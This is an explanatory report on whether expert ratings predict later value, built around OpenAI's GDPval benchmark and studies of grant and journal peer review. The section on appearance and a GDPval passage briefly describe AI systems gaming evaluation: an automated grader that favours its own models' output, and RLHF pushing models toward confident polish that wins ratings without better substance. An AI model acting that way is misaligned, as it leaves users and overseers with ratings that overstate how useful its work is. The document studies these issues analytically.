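# Do expert ratings of finished work predict its later value?

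## What the question is, and how expert ratings of AI work are made

Legal briefs, market analyses, nursing care plans and slide decks have no answer key, so people usually judge their quality by asking someone in the same trade to read them. Research funders and journals choose among submissions this way, and AI developers now use the method to measure their systems. An expert reads two finished pieces of work for the same task, without knowing who or what made them, and picks the better one. A separate question is whether the expert's pick also does its job better when someone uses it. Researchers have studied this closely for some kinds of work and hardly at all for others.

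GDPval is OpenAI's benchmark of professional work. One of its tasks, which Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) printed on a conference poster, is set at a private golf club in Hawaii that lets new and prospective members live on the property while they buy or build a house. The club's concierges need a written procedure for booking those stays, as a PDF with every step, screenshots, professional branding and a layout that works in print and on screen. A human professional made one PDF, and GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, made another. A grader who knows concierge work compares the two unlabelled PDFs alongside the source notes and chooses between them.

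The grader can check whether the screenshots are legible and, with patience, whether each step matches the notes, but can't see a new concierge follow step six on a busy morning and book the wrong week. If the grader picks the better-looking PDF and it leaves out a step, the club will find out at the first reservation that needs that step. But a clean layout may also be what keeps the staff from making mistakes, in which case the grader's preference was a good guide to the PDF's usefulness. We can't tell which is true from the grader's choice alone.

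### Ratings, outcomes and the strength of the link

A *review-time rating* is a score or preference that an expert gives after reading a piece of work, before anyone has seen how well it works in use. A *later outcome* is what people observe after the work has been used. For the golf club, it might be the share of reservations that staff enter correctly over the next six months. For a scientific paper, it might be citations or a successful replication, and for software, the number of defects.

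*Reliability* is how closely independent reviewers agree when they rate the same work. *Predictive validity* is how strongly their ratings correlate with later outcomes. Reliable ratings can still lack predictive validity. For example, reviewers who all rated work by the color of its headings would agree with one another, but their ratings would not predict its later value.

Researchers usually express predictive validity as a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no link) to 1 (a perfect link). The correlations that matter here are mostly small, and they are easier to picture as the chance that the higher-rated of two works also has the better outcome. If ratings and outcomes both follow a bell curve, that chance is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation.

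| Correlation | Chance that the higher-rated of two works does better | Share of the variation in outcomes that goes with ratings | Average outcome of the top-rated tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50th percentile |
| 0.2 | 56% | 4% | 64th percentile |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 81st percentile |

If expert ratings correlate with later value at 0.2, an expert choosing between two pieces of work picks the more valuable one only slightly more often than a coin flip would. At 0.5, the expert still picks the less valuable one a third of the time. Even a correlation of 0.2 is useful to a funder who picks a hundred projects out of a thousand, because a small edge adds up over many choices.

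### How GDPval works

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the leading example of expert rating applied to AI. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, the researchers chose the occupations that earn the most in total wages and consist mainly of digital work. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and shipping clerks.

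Professionals from those occupations then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each had at least four years' experience, 14 on average, and had passed an interview, a background check and a quiz. A task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a *deliverable*, the finished product the professional made in response. Reviewers went over each of the 1,320 tasks five times on average, and the writers revised them between reviews. OpenAI publicly released 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the paper's headline scores are based on these. The professionals estimated that these 220 tasks take just under seven hours each on average.

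The model under test gets the same request and files and produces its own deliverable in one go. Another professional from the same occupation receives the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. The ranking places the model's work above, level with or below the human's. For the 2025 results, each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes for graders new to a task. This careful reading is the best feature of the design, so haste will not be the main reason if these ratings fail to predict how work fares in use.

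A model's *win rate* is the share of comparisons its deliverables win. Some published win rates also count ties, which makes the rates higher. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard shows both versions.

Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Average agreement across all pairs of graders is 71%. Two graders choosing at random would average 50% if they picked between win and loss, and 56% if they could also pick a tie, so 71% is well above chance but far from full agreement. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work graders could easily tell from a professional's and seldom preferred.

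Since expert grading is slow and expensive, the team also trained an automated grader on top of GPT-5. It receives the two deliverables, the request, the files and a scoring guide, and it agrees with the human graders 66% of the time. It agrees with them less often when judging the more capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. When OpenAI announced the benchmark in *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), it called the grader less reliable than experts and declined to replace them with it. Even a perfect automated grader would only predict which deliverable an expert would prefer, so its ratings would differ from later value wherever expert preferences do.

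### Scores since 2025

In the first round, in September 2025, graders rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Scores had risen by April 2026, when OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported wins or ties in 84.9% of comparisons for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for its predecessor GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

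The testing firm Artificial Analysis has tested newer models on its own adaptation of the tasks, GDPval-AA v2. It reports scores in Elo points, the chess rating system in which the gap between two scores corresponds to an expected share of head-to-head wins. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed the newer GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which on the usual chess scale means losing about 56 of 100 direct comparisons. But on GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over professional documents with fixed criteria, GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks differ, and GPT-6 Astra also took about half as many working steps on the GDPval tasks (24 against 45), so little can be concluded from this one reversal. It does show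 that a new model can score higher than its predecessor on one kind of test and lower on another.

### What sits inside a win or a loss

A score of 85% means that graders found the model's work at least as good as the professional's in 85 of 100 comparisons. This is different from the share of work that is fit for use, as the GDPval team's follow-up shows. The team asked other experts from the same occupations how bad GPT-5's deliverables were on the tasks it had lost.

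The most common verdict, given in roughly half of these ratings, was that GPT-5's work was acceptable but the human's was stronger. About 29% of the ratings were "bad", meaning that the work was not fit for use, or "catastrophic". The catastrophic ratings, about 3% of the total, were for work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real life, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert disagreed with the first and thought GPT-5's work was better.

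A loss in GDPval can reflect anything from a missing detail to a danger to a patient, and another expert might not judge it a loss at all. The win rate counts all of these losses equally. The follow-up covered only losses, so it gives no figure for serious errors in deliverables that won. Its ratings were also made at review time, by experts who read the work and imagined what would happen if somebody used it.

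The distinction has practical weight, because the paper turns win rates into estimates of time saved. In one scenario a professional lets the model try once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if it falls short. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the review time (109 minutes), *H* the time a human needs (404 minutes) and *w* the win rate. GPT-5 on its own was 90 times faster than a professional. With a win rate of 39% and the review and rework added, the gain shrank to a factor of 1.12. The formula treats every win as usable work and every loss as a full redo. The second assumption is too harsh, given that about half of the re-graded losses were acceptable. The first may be too generous, and GDPval contains nothing to check it with. Patwardhan and colleagues themselves point out that the calculation leaves out the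 cost of catastrophic mistakes.

Graders' written reasons give some idea of what drives their choices. In the final version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to help sort these reasons into types of failure. For GPT-5, graders reported factual errors in 2.2% of all samples, omitted content in 5.4% and broken formatting in 5.1%. They conclude that factual errors are relatively rare and that much of the difference between models comes from how well they follow instructions and format their work. That is true of the failures graders wrote about, but the count leaves out any they didn't notice, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is easier to overlook than a broken layout.

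### Layout, correctness and a five-point gain

One experiment in the paper comes close to addressing *polish*, the qualities of presentation that can change without changing the substance. Many of GPT-5's failures were simple formatting errors, so the team wrote a long prompt with instructions to check its work before submitting it. The model had to convert every page or slide to an image, look for cut-off or overlapping text, compare the deliverable with the request, and open each file to make sure it worked. It also had to avoid unusual characters and needless length.

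The model inspected its own pages in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

Those five points may reflect better content as well as better appearance. Most of the published prompt is about layout, but it also made the model go back over the request, and a model that does so may well add a section it had forgotten. In the same round of improvements, the team let the model fetch material from the web and had GPT-5 choose the best of four attempts, and either change could have improved the content. Layout can also affect substance, as when a black square over a line of a dosage table hides the dose. To separate the effects, one would have to fix the layout without changing any words or numbers, fix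 the content without changing the layout, and have experts grade both versions.

The overall ranking in 2025 raises the same difficulty. Claude Opus 4.1 came first and did especially well on document formatting and slide layout, while OpenAI described GPT-5 as stronger on accuracy. Graders may have rewarded good looks, but looks can be part of the request. The golf club asked for a document that was easy to follow and professionally branded, so a grader who marks down an ugly one is following the request.

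The comparisons also may not have been fully blind. The team removed model names from the files but left style and content alone, and they admit that experts may have guessed where a deliverable came from. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognises a machine's style might mark the work down out of distrust or up out of admiration. The paper does not estimate either effect, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

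### After the grader has chosen

GDPval records graders' verdicts on deliverables, but not what happened when anyone used them. No concierge booked a stay with either PDF, no court ruled on the briefs, and no patient's recovery depended on the care plans. The model gets one attempt and no client feedback, so the benchmark also leaves out revision, the stage at which much professional work improves or fails. It excludes tasks that need confidential data, unwritten know-how or conversation with colleagues.

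OpenAI has since compared GDPval results with how businesses use its models, though not with what happened to any deliverable. In OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar studied 19 types of business department, such as engineering, sales and research. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval also tended to move more of their requests to OpenAI's most capable models, with a correlation of 0.34. By the formula above, if one picks two departments at random, the one with the larger GDPval gain also shows the larger shift in requests about 61% of the time.

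With only 19 data points, the 95% interval is wide, from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes no link at all. Use is also a weak measure of value. A sales team may send more requests because the last proposal won the contract, or because it looked impressive, even though the team hasn't yet heard from the customer.

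## Four answers and the reasons for them

GDPval has no data on what happens to work after it is graded, so how much weight its win rates deserve depends on how good expert ratings are in general. People who have studied or relied on such ratings disagree. Some hold that ratings carry information about merit. Others think experts can reject weak work but can't rank good work. A third group thinks ratings mostly reward appearance. A fourth objects to judging ratings by later outcomes, such as citations or sales, because those may be a worse guide to quality than the ratings are. Much of the argument comes from science, where panels have scored grant proposals and papers for decades.

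### Experts see merit that a track record does not show

The economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied the panels that score biomedical grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They found that among applicants with similar publications, past grants, experience and institutions, better scores still went with more citations and patents. This is evidence against the common complaint that such panels simply reward famous scientists and elite universities, because if they did, scores wouldn't predict outcomes among applicants with equally good records. In *Does Peer Review Really Work?*, an interview published by Boston University, Agha takes this to mean that reviewers contribute expertise of their own. Someone who knows the field can see things that aren't on a CV, such as that a method won't work on the proposed samples or that a question has just become answerable.

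Agha doesn't say that panels are infallible or that peer review is the best way to hand out money. She and Li had no other system to compare it with.

For AI work the argument is more practical. Software can check whether a program passes its tests, but not whether a memo gives a client sound advice. Patwardhan and colleagues add that adoption rates and GDP growth, the usual measures of AI's economic effect, can trail a new technology by years. A company choosing between two models this month can't wait that long, but it can get an expert's opinion now.

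*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to ask experts which document they prefer instead of asking them to score each one against a checklist. A checklist covers only what its writer thought of beforehand, while an experienced lawyer comparing two documents can respond to strategic judgment or persuasive force without having to define either. The researchers built a quality ranking into the documents by varying the instructions to a single AI model. When practicing attorneys tried both methods, their preferences recovered that ranking much better than their checklist scores did. This shows that the attorneys noticed the differences, but it is not yet evidence that the preferred document would have served a client better.

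*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) estimates the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. It uses GDPval's expert deliverables as reference points, but treats a comparison with them as a measure of relative judged quality, not of money saved.

### Experts can reject weak work but can't rank the good

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) looked back at the 2014 round of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that they had chaired. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, because quality scores correlated with later citations for rejected papers but not for accepted papers. About half of the variation in scores came from opinions particular to individual reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers gave different weights to qualities such as novelty and rigour, which a single score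 combines.

Rejecting may be easier than ranking because a fatal flaw is often visible on the page, such as a missing control group or a gap in a proof. The importance of a sound project depends on what its experiments find and what other people discover in the meantime, which no reviewer can know in advance. The microbiologists Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, make this central to their case against NIH's rankings. They argue that panels have to forecast a project's future, and they cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts forecast badly and overrate their skill at it.

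Fang and Casadevall also object to how panels work. Only two or three members read an application closely, which is too few for a precise score. When several applications look equally good, reviewers may judge them on "grantsmanship", or skill at writing applications, which no one has linked to productive research. Scarce funding makes these problems worse. When NIH could fund more than half of applications, a good proposal usually survived one hostile reviewer. By 2016 some NIH institutes were funding only about one in ten, and a single bad score could prevent a project from being funded. Fang and Casadevall still want experts to read every application, because they think experts can generally weed out proposals that are infeasible, badly conceived or too slight to advance science.

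### The modified lottery

If reviewers can identify weak applications but can't reliably rank the rest, a funder could ask them only to screen out the weak ones, then choose among the others by lottery. Fang and Casadevall propose that reviewers sort applications into meritorious and non-meritorious, and write critiques only for the non-meritorious ones, which applicants may revise and resubmit. A computer would then give each meritorious application a random number, and NIH would fund them in that order until the money ran out.

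If there is money for 10% of applications, the pool might hold the top 20 to 30%, so each entrant would have a chance between one in three and one in two. Losing applications go into the next draw four months later without a rewrite, and each researcher may enter only one application per draw. If the odds stayed at one in three, an applicant would have about a 70% chance of winning at least once in three draws. But losing applications would build up in the pool, so the odds would fall unless reviewers let in fewer new ones.

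Fang and Casadevall expect the main gain to be fairness, since a panel member's prejudices can't affect a random draw, though they can still affect who gets into the pool. They also expect savings, because panels would no longer need to meet to argue over rankings. New investigators could have a separate draw with better odds, and NIH staff could step in for people who repeatedly reach the pool but lose the draw.

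A lottery does not pick better projects, however. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove that a funder who knows the probabilities linking scores to quality never needs to draw lots to get the best expected result. The expected value of a lottery is an average over the selections it might produce, so the best of those selections is at least as good. If scores carry even a little information about the top proposals, funding the highest scorers gives higher expected quality than a draw. A funder would need another reason to use a lottery, such as fairness or cost. Goldberg and colleagues add that a funder who can't put probabilities on the outcomes may want a lottery as protection against the worst case.

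Funders have adopted versions of the idea anyway, starting with New Zealand's Health Research Council in 2013. At the British Academy, about 60% of applicants for small research grants pass the quality check and enter the draw, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*.

Many schemes fund the best-scored proposals automatically, reject the worst and draw lots for those in between, which brings back some of the arbitrariness the draw was meant to remove. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, give an example with eight proposals and two awards, where one proposal wins outright and two others draw for the remaining award. Raising one review of a fourth proposal by one point moves it into the draw, which increases its chance from zero to one in three and reduces the other two proposals' chances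 from one in two to one in three. They suggest letting the chance of funding rise in a straight line with the score, from zero at a lower cut-off to certainty at an upper one. This would suit a funder who thinks that scores near the funding line carry only a little information.

NIH has moved away from fine rankings, though it has not adopted a lottery. It no longer allows its institutes to use paylines, which are percentile cutoffs for funding (NIH, 2026). Currently, each application that a panel discusses receives a score averaged over all voting reviewers and, where applicable, a percentile rank (Cobb, 2026, *NIH Proposes Changes to Peer Review Reporting Outcomes*). *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (NIH, 2026) proposes sorting applications into three bands: "most competitive" for the top 25%, "competitive" for the next 25%, and "not discussed".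 Officials would still choose which applications to fund, based on the reviews and NIH's priorities and budget.

### Readers reward appearance

A grader notices layout, fluent prose and a confident tone within the first minute, but an error can take hours to find because the grader may have to redo a calculation or look up every case a brief cites. Even GDPval's careful graders had far too little time to redo the work they compared. How easily a reader takes something in, which psychologists call *processing fluency*, can affect whether the reader judges a text to be true or good.

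Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* that feedback on AI systems relies heavily on what is easy to notice, such as fluency and coherence, because developers usually collect it right after someone reads a model's answer, before that person has acted on it or checked its claims. In their study, eight people rated chatbot conversations and then reconsidered their ratings after a related event, such as a travel booking. Most changes in trust were downward. The sample is too small to prove much, but the study did follow AI output from a first rating into use.

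The argument gets stronger when someone works to win ratings. Polish can be a sign of quality among human professionals, because someone who takes care over the headings has often taken care over the calculations. But it is reliable only as long as careless people find polish hard to produce. Once software can give any work a professional finish, readers learn little about the substance from the finish, and anyone who gains from high ratings has a reason to focus on the parts graders look at.

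AI developers do this on a large scale. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If a confident tone raises ratings, training will make the model sound more confident whether or not its answers have improved, even if no one intends this.

But good presentation can also help the people who use the work. At NeurIPS, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their quality scores did, and Cortes and Lawrence suspect that this confidence reflects how clear the paper is. Polish therefore makes ratings misleading only if it raises them by more than it raises the usefulness of the work.

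### Later outcomes are a poor yardstick

Legal briefs show why outcomes can be a poor measure of quality. A strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic, and a weak one can win because the law is on its side. Yang and colleagues argue that ratings might measure the quality of briefs accurately even if they don't match court decisions. Ratings that match the decisions closely might only mean that the raters can tell which side has the better case. Similarly, a product may sell because of its advertising budget, and a paper may collect citations because its field became fashionable.

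Reviewers may also have good reasons to judge something other than future success. Under the 2014 NeurIPS instructions, reviewers were to score a paper's quality and judge its likely impact separately. According to the instructions, a paper can be technically strong and still generate little follow-up research. A reviewer is right to give such a paper a high score for quality, even if hardly anyone cites it.

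*How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (2026) turns this view into a rule for benchmarks. Only expert judgments may serve as the answer key, while audience engagement data are for training and analysis. A speaker in an NIH webinar objected on similar grounds to a system in which everything depends on how many papers someone writes. But the speaker proposed looking at how the work affects its field, which is also a later outcome and is harder to measure.

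An outcome can be a useful test of ratings even if it depends heavily on luck. Suppose the quality of a work accounts for a quarter of the variation in outcomes and luck for the rest. A perfect rating would then correlate with outcomes at 0.5, which a large study would easily detect. Fashion is a worse problem, because reviewers and later readers may share the same fashions. Ratings would then predict citations even if neither tracked quality. Still, if someone rejects every outcome, no finding could show that their ratings are wrong. A defender of ratings should be able to name an outcome that would count, such as the share of bookings that the golf club's staff enter correctly.

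### Which answers fit together

Experts can be informative on average and still rank the best work badly. Suppose that ratings correlate with outcomes at 0.5 across all submissions, and that both follow a bell curve. Among the top-rated fifth, the correlation falls to about 0.26, even though the experts are no worse at judging those works. Ratings within that group are similar, so other influences explain more of the differences in outcomes. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. In Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*, the economist Lars Lefgren said of Li and Agha's results that reviewers "do on average have a clue". That view is compatible with Fang and Casadevall's support for a lottery.

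Fang and Casadevall disagree with Agha, however, about the best-scored grants. Agha says that grants scored in the top 1 or 2% are more likely to produce highly cited work than grants scored in the top 10%. Fang and Casadevall report that in their reanalysis of the best-scored 20% of grants, scores predicted productivity barely better than chance. The blog Nintil sides with Li and Agha. Both sides use citations or publications as the outcome, so doubts about those measures weaken both arguments. Fang and Casadevall ask whether publication counts are the right measure of scientific success, but their claim that panels can't rank good proposals depends on such measures.

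Whether ratings are useful or misleading may also depend on how the work was made. Ratings could be a fair guide to grant proposals from the 1980s but a poor one to the output of a model trained on ratings. Reviewers could even fail to screen out weak work in that case. Muddled structure and clumsy prose used to be signs of careless work, and a reviewer who relied on them would let through weak work that an AI system had tidied up.

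### Findings that would decide between them

The disagreements are about five questions: how much experts agree, whether ratings predict outcomes, how much polish matters, what happens when people optimise for ratings, and which outcome should count.

| Point in dispute | Possible finding | Position it would count against |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Experts hardly agree, even about which work is weak | Ratings are informative; ratings are a filter |
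| Prediction | Ratings predict nothing across the full range of work | Ratings are informative; ratings are a filter |
| Prediction | Ratings clearly predict outcomes among the best-rated works | Ratings are only a filter |
| Polish | Better presentation of the same substance leaves ratings unchanged | Ratings reward appearance |
| Polish | Better presentation raises ratings more than correcting a serious error does | Ratings are informative |
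| Optimisation | Work made to win ratings also does better in use, by a similar margin | Ratings reward appearance |
| Optimisation | Ratings rise while the work does no better in use | Ratings are informative, at least for work made this way |
| Choice of outcome | Very different outcomes favour the same works, and ratings predict them all | Outcomes are a poor yardstick |
| Choice of outcome | Different outcomes favour different works | Any position that relies on a single outcome |

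We would learn less from high agreement among experts than from low agreement because, as Yang and colleagues warn, the experts may all be responding to the same surface features. It is also hard to interpret a finding that ratings fail to predict later value when researchers have followed only highly rated work, or have chosen an outcome that the reviewers weren't trying to judge.

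## How far experts agree with one another

If one expert gives a grant application 6 points out of 7 and another gives it 3, the two scores can't both be good forecasts of what the project will achieve. If such gaps are common, a single expert's score can't predict outcomes well, even if the experts know a lot as a group. Disagreement therefore limits predictive validity, and researchers can estimate that limit without following up any projects.

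### From disagreement to a ceiling on prediction

The usual measure of reliability is the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the works. The rest comes from the reviewers and from chance. Reliability limits correlations through a formula that statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of ratings × reliability of outcomes)

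The true correlation between ratings and later value is the one researchers would find if they could average away the random error in both measures. It can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability, even if later value is measured perfectly.

Adding reviewers raises the ceiling, because their individual errors partly cancel out. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* reviewers:

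*k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC),

where ICC is the figure for a single reviewer.

In *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*, Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2012) analysed 23,414 ratings of 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. The reliability of a single reviewer's rating (the ICC) was 0.26, which is typical. Averaging three reviewers' ratings raises this to 0.78 / 1.52, or about 0.51. No outcome could correlate with these averages at more than the square root of 0.51, or about 0.72.

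| Reviewers | Reliability of their average | Highest possible correlation with outcomes | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.47 |

It takes nine reviewers here to reach a reliability of 0.75, which researchers commonly call "good". Going from one reviewer to three improves reliability about as much as going from three to nine.

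The table assumes a perfectly measured outcome, but citations and sales depend partly on luck. If the outcome's reliability is 0.5, the ceiling for three reviewers falls from 0.72 to about 0.51. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then imply a true correlation of about 0.6. Experts would collectively know more than the observed correlation suggests, but a funder with three reviewers per application would still have to choose using scores that correlate with the outcome at 0.3.

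### Four Norwegian funders

For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews, written by 6,014 reviewers between 2013 and 2024, of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders that all score applications from 1 to 7. They registered their questions and methods before the analysis. The main analysis used the 89,284 reviews left after exclusions, mostly of applications without two reviews of the same type.

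| Funder | Average distance of a score from the application's mean | ICC, one reviewer | ICC, average of the actual reviewers | Reviewers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Dam | 0.54 points | 0.18 | 0.50 | 14 |
| Research Council | 0.56 points | 0.23 | 0.50 | 11 |
| Kavli Trust | 1.00 points | 0.26 | 0.61 | 9 |
| Cancer Society | 0.66 points | 0.29 | 0.65 | 8 |

The funders used an average of 3.5 to 4.7 reviewers per application, which gave reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. Under the attenuation formula, these reliabilities cap any correlation with outcomes at 0.71 to 0.81. The scores could still be useful predictors under that cap, so disagreement alone can't show that they are worthless.

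Foundation Dam has both the smallest gaps between reviewers and the lowest ICC. Its applications receive similar scores, so even small gaps between reviewers are large compared with the differences between applications. The Kavli Trust's reviewers differ by almost twice as many points, but its applications also receive a much wider spread of scores. An ICC therefore depends on the works being rated as well as on the reviewers. The same reviewers would get a higher ICC if they also rated some very weak applications.

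Hesselberg and colleagues tested fifteen predictions about what makes reviewers disagree, and the data supported four. Contrary to expectation, reviewers chosen for their expertise in the application's subject disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers, which was the largest effect. Specialists may notice debatable choices of method that a generalist would miss, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Reviewers with more responsibility for an application disagreed about 6% less. Disagreement fell by about 12% over ten years.

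### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Hesselberg and colleagues sort the causes of disagreement using a scheme from Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgments. *Level noise* arises because some reviewers are stricter than others about everything. *Pattern noise* arises because reviewers differ in which works they judge strictly, as when one is hard on statistical proposals and another on interview-based ones. *Occasion noise* is the difference between the scores the same reviewer would give the same work on different days.

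Level noise, the variation that comes from some reviewers being stricter than others, is the easiest kind to remove, since a funder can subtract each reviewer's average score. But it was small in Norway. Hesselberg and colleagues measured how far each review fell from the average for its application, then estimated how much of the variation in those distances came from each source. Reviewers' stable tendencies accounted for 3.1%, applications for 24.1%, and differences between funders for 17.0%. Nearly all of the difference between funders was due to the Kavli Trust, which had a pool of only twelve reviewers. The largest share, 55.2%, was unexplained variation within applications. When the researchers adjusted every reviewer's scores to remove strictness and leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5%.

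The 24.1% means that reviewers disagree more about some applications than others, perhaps because those applications are vague or unusual. It does not mean that quality explains about a quarter of the scores. The remaining 55.2% mixes pattern and occasion noise, and separating the two requires asking reviewers to score the same application twice.

Blind pairwise comparison removes level noise, the differences in how strict graders are, because a strict grader who must choose between two pieces of work can't mark both down. If level noise is as small among AI graders as among Norwegian grant reviewers, removing it helps little. A grader who puts accuracy first and another who puts clarity first can still choose different winners.

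### Trials of feedback and training

Feedback on scoring habits has done little, perhaps because it mainly targets level noise. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 42 Foundation Dam reviewers to two kinds of report. One group learned, before and during the review period, how each member's scores compared with the whole committee's. The other group got one general report on the committee's scores in the previous round.

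The analysis covered 2,398 pairs of reviews. On a ten-point scale, the average gap between two reviewers fell from 2.2 to 1.9 points with individual feedback and from 2.0 to 1.8 with the general report. The difference between these changes was not significant. Agreement on whether applications were eligible at all improved only in the group given the general report, which the researchers suspect was a chance result. The trial had no group without feedback, so it can't show whether both reports helped or reviewers just gained experience.

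An earlier trial by Sattler and colleagues, which the same paper describes, looks much more encouraging. Reviewers who watched an 11-minute training video reached an ICC of 0.89, against 0.61 for reviewers who received only written information. But the reviewers scored statements written to match particular points on the scale, not actual proposals. The video taught people to use the scale consistently, but they might still disagree about how serious a flaw is in a real application.

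Hesselberg and colleagues report that a recent Cochrane review, a systematic summary of trials, found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method works. They expect clearer criteria and additional reviewers to help more than trying to fix individual reviewers, but they expect even these gains to be modest.

### Journals, and an exception in Brussels

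Journal reviewers agree with one another about as little as grant reviewers do. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts. The average ICC was 0.34, or 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight. Some studies instead reported Cohen's kappa, which averaged 0.17 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

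Larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues suspect that small studies were published mainly when they found that reviewers agreed, which would make the 0.34 too high. Reviewers agreed no more in the natural sciences than in the social sciences. Hiding authors' names made no detectable difference to agreement, though only three of the results came from journals that hid them. Blinding may protect against favouritism, but reviewers can still disagree about what makes a paper good.

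For grants, the review *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* lists single-reviewer reliabilities of 0.19, 0.21 and 0.23, along with two studies that found much higher agreement. One of the two, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015), examined 24,897 proposals to the European Union's Marie Curie programme for researchers' training and careers. Each proposal had three independent reviews, and the study found an intraclass correlation of 0.67. If we cautiously treat this as the reliability of the three reviews averaged together, it still implies about 0.40 for a single reviewer.

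The reviewers may have agreed partly because CVs gave them something definite to judge. More than four-fifths of the proposals were for individual fellowships, and one of the five criteria for those was the researcher.

### The same applications before four panels

Most studies of grant review compare a few reviewers of each application. Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, instead reproduced the whole NIH review process and gave the same applications to many reviewers. They recruited 43 reviewers and collected 25 real applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, NIH had funded some of these applications at once and the others only after revision.

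The NIH reviewers did not agree about the quality of the grant applications, either in their scores or written critiques. A review's result seemed to depend more on who read the application than on the research it proposed. One of the researchers said that each reviewer was internally consistent, but that there was no consistency between reviewers in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score (Hamilton, 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*).

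In this experiment, discussion increased agreement among reviewers on the same panel, but not between panels. In *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, the slides for a 2017 talk, Carnes and Pier (2017) measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Before the four panels met, alpha was 0.08 across reviewers. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between them, which is about chance level.

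Panel members spent about half an hour in total reminding one another what the scores were supposed to mean. Members' scores converged more in panels that spent longer on this, but four panels are too few to establish a pattern. Anyone who saw only one panel's final scores would think the process was fairly reliable. Measuring the reliability of a group decision requires a second group to score the same work without hearing the first group's discussion.

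NIH reviewers may still be able to tell good applications from bad. All 25 applications eventually won funding, so their range of quality was narrow, which lowers an ICC just as it lowers a correlation. Suppose the ICC is 0.30 for all submissions, and removing the weak ones eliminates two-thirds of the real variation in quality. If the reviewers' errors stay the same size, the ICC falls to about 0.13.

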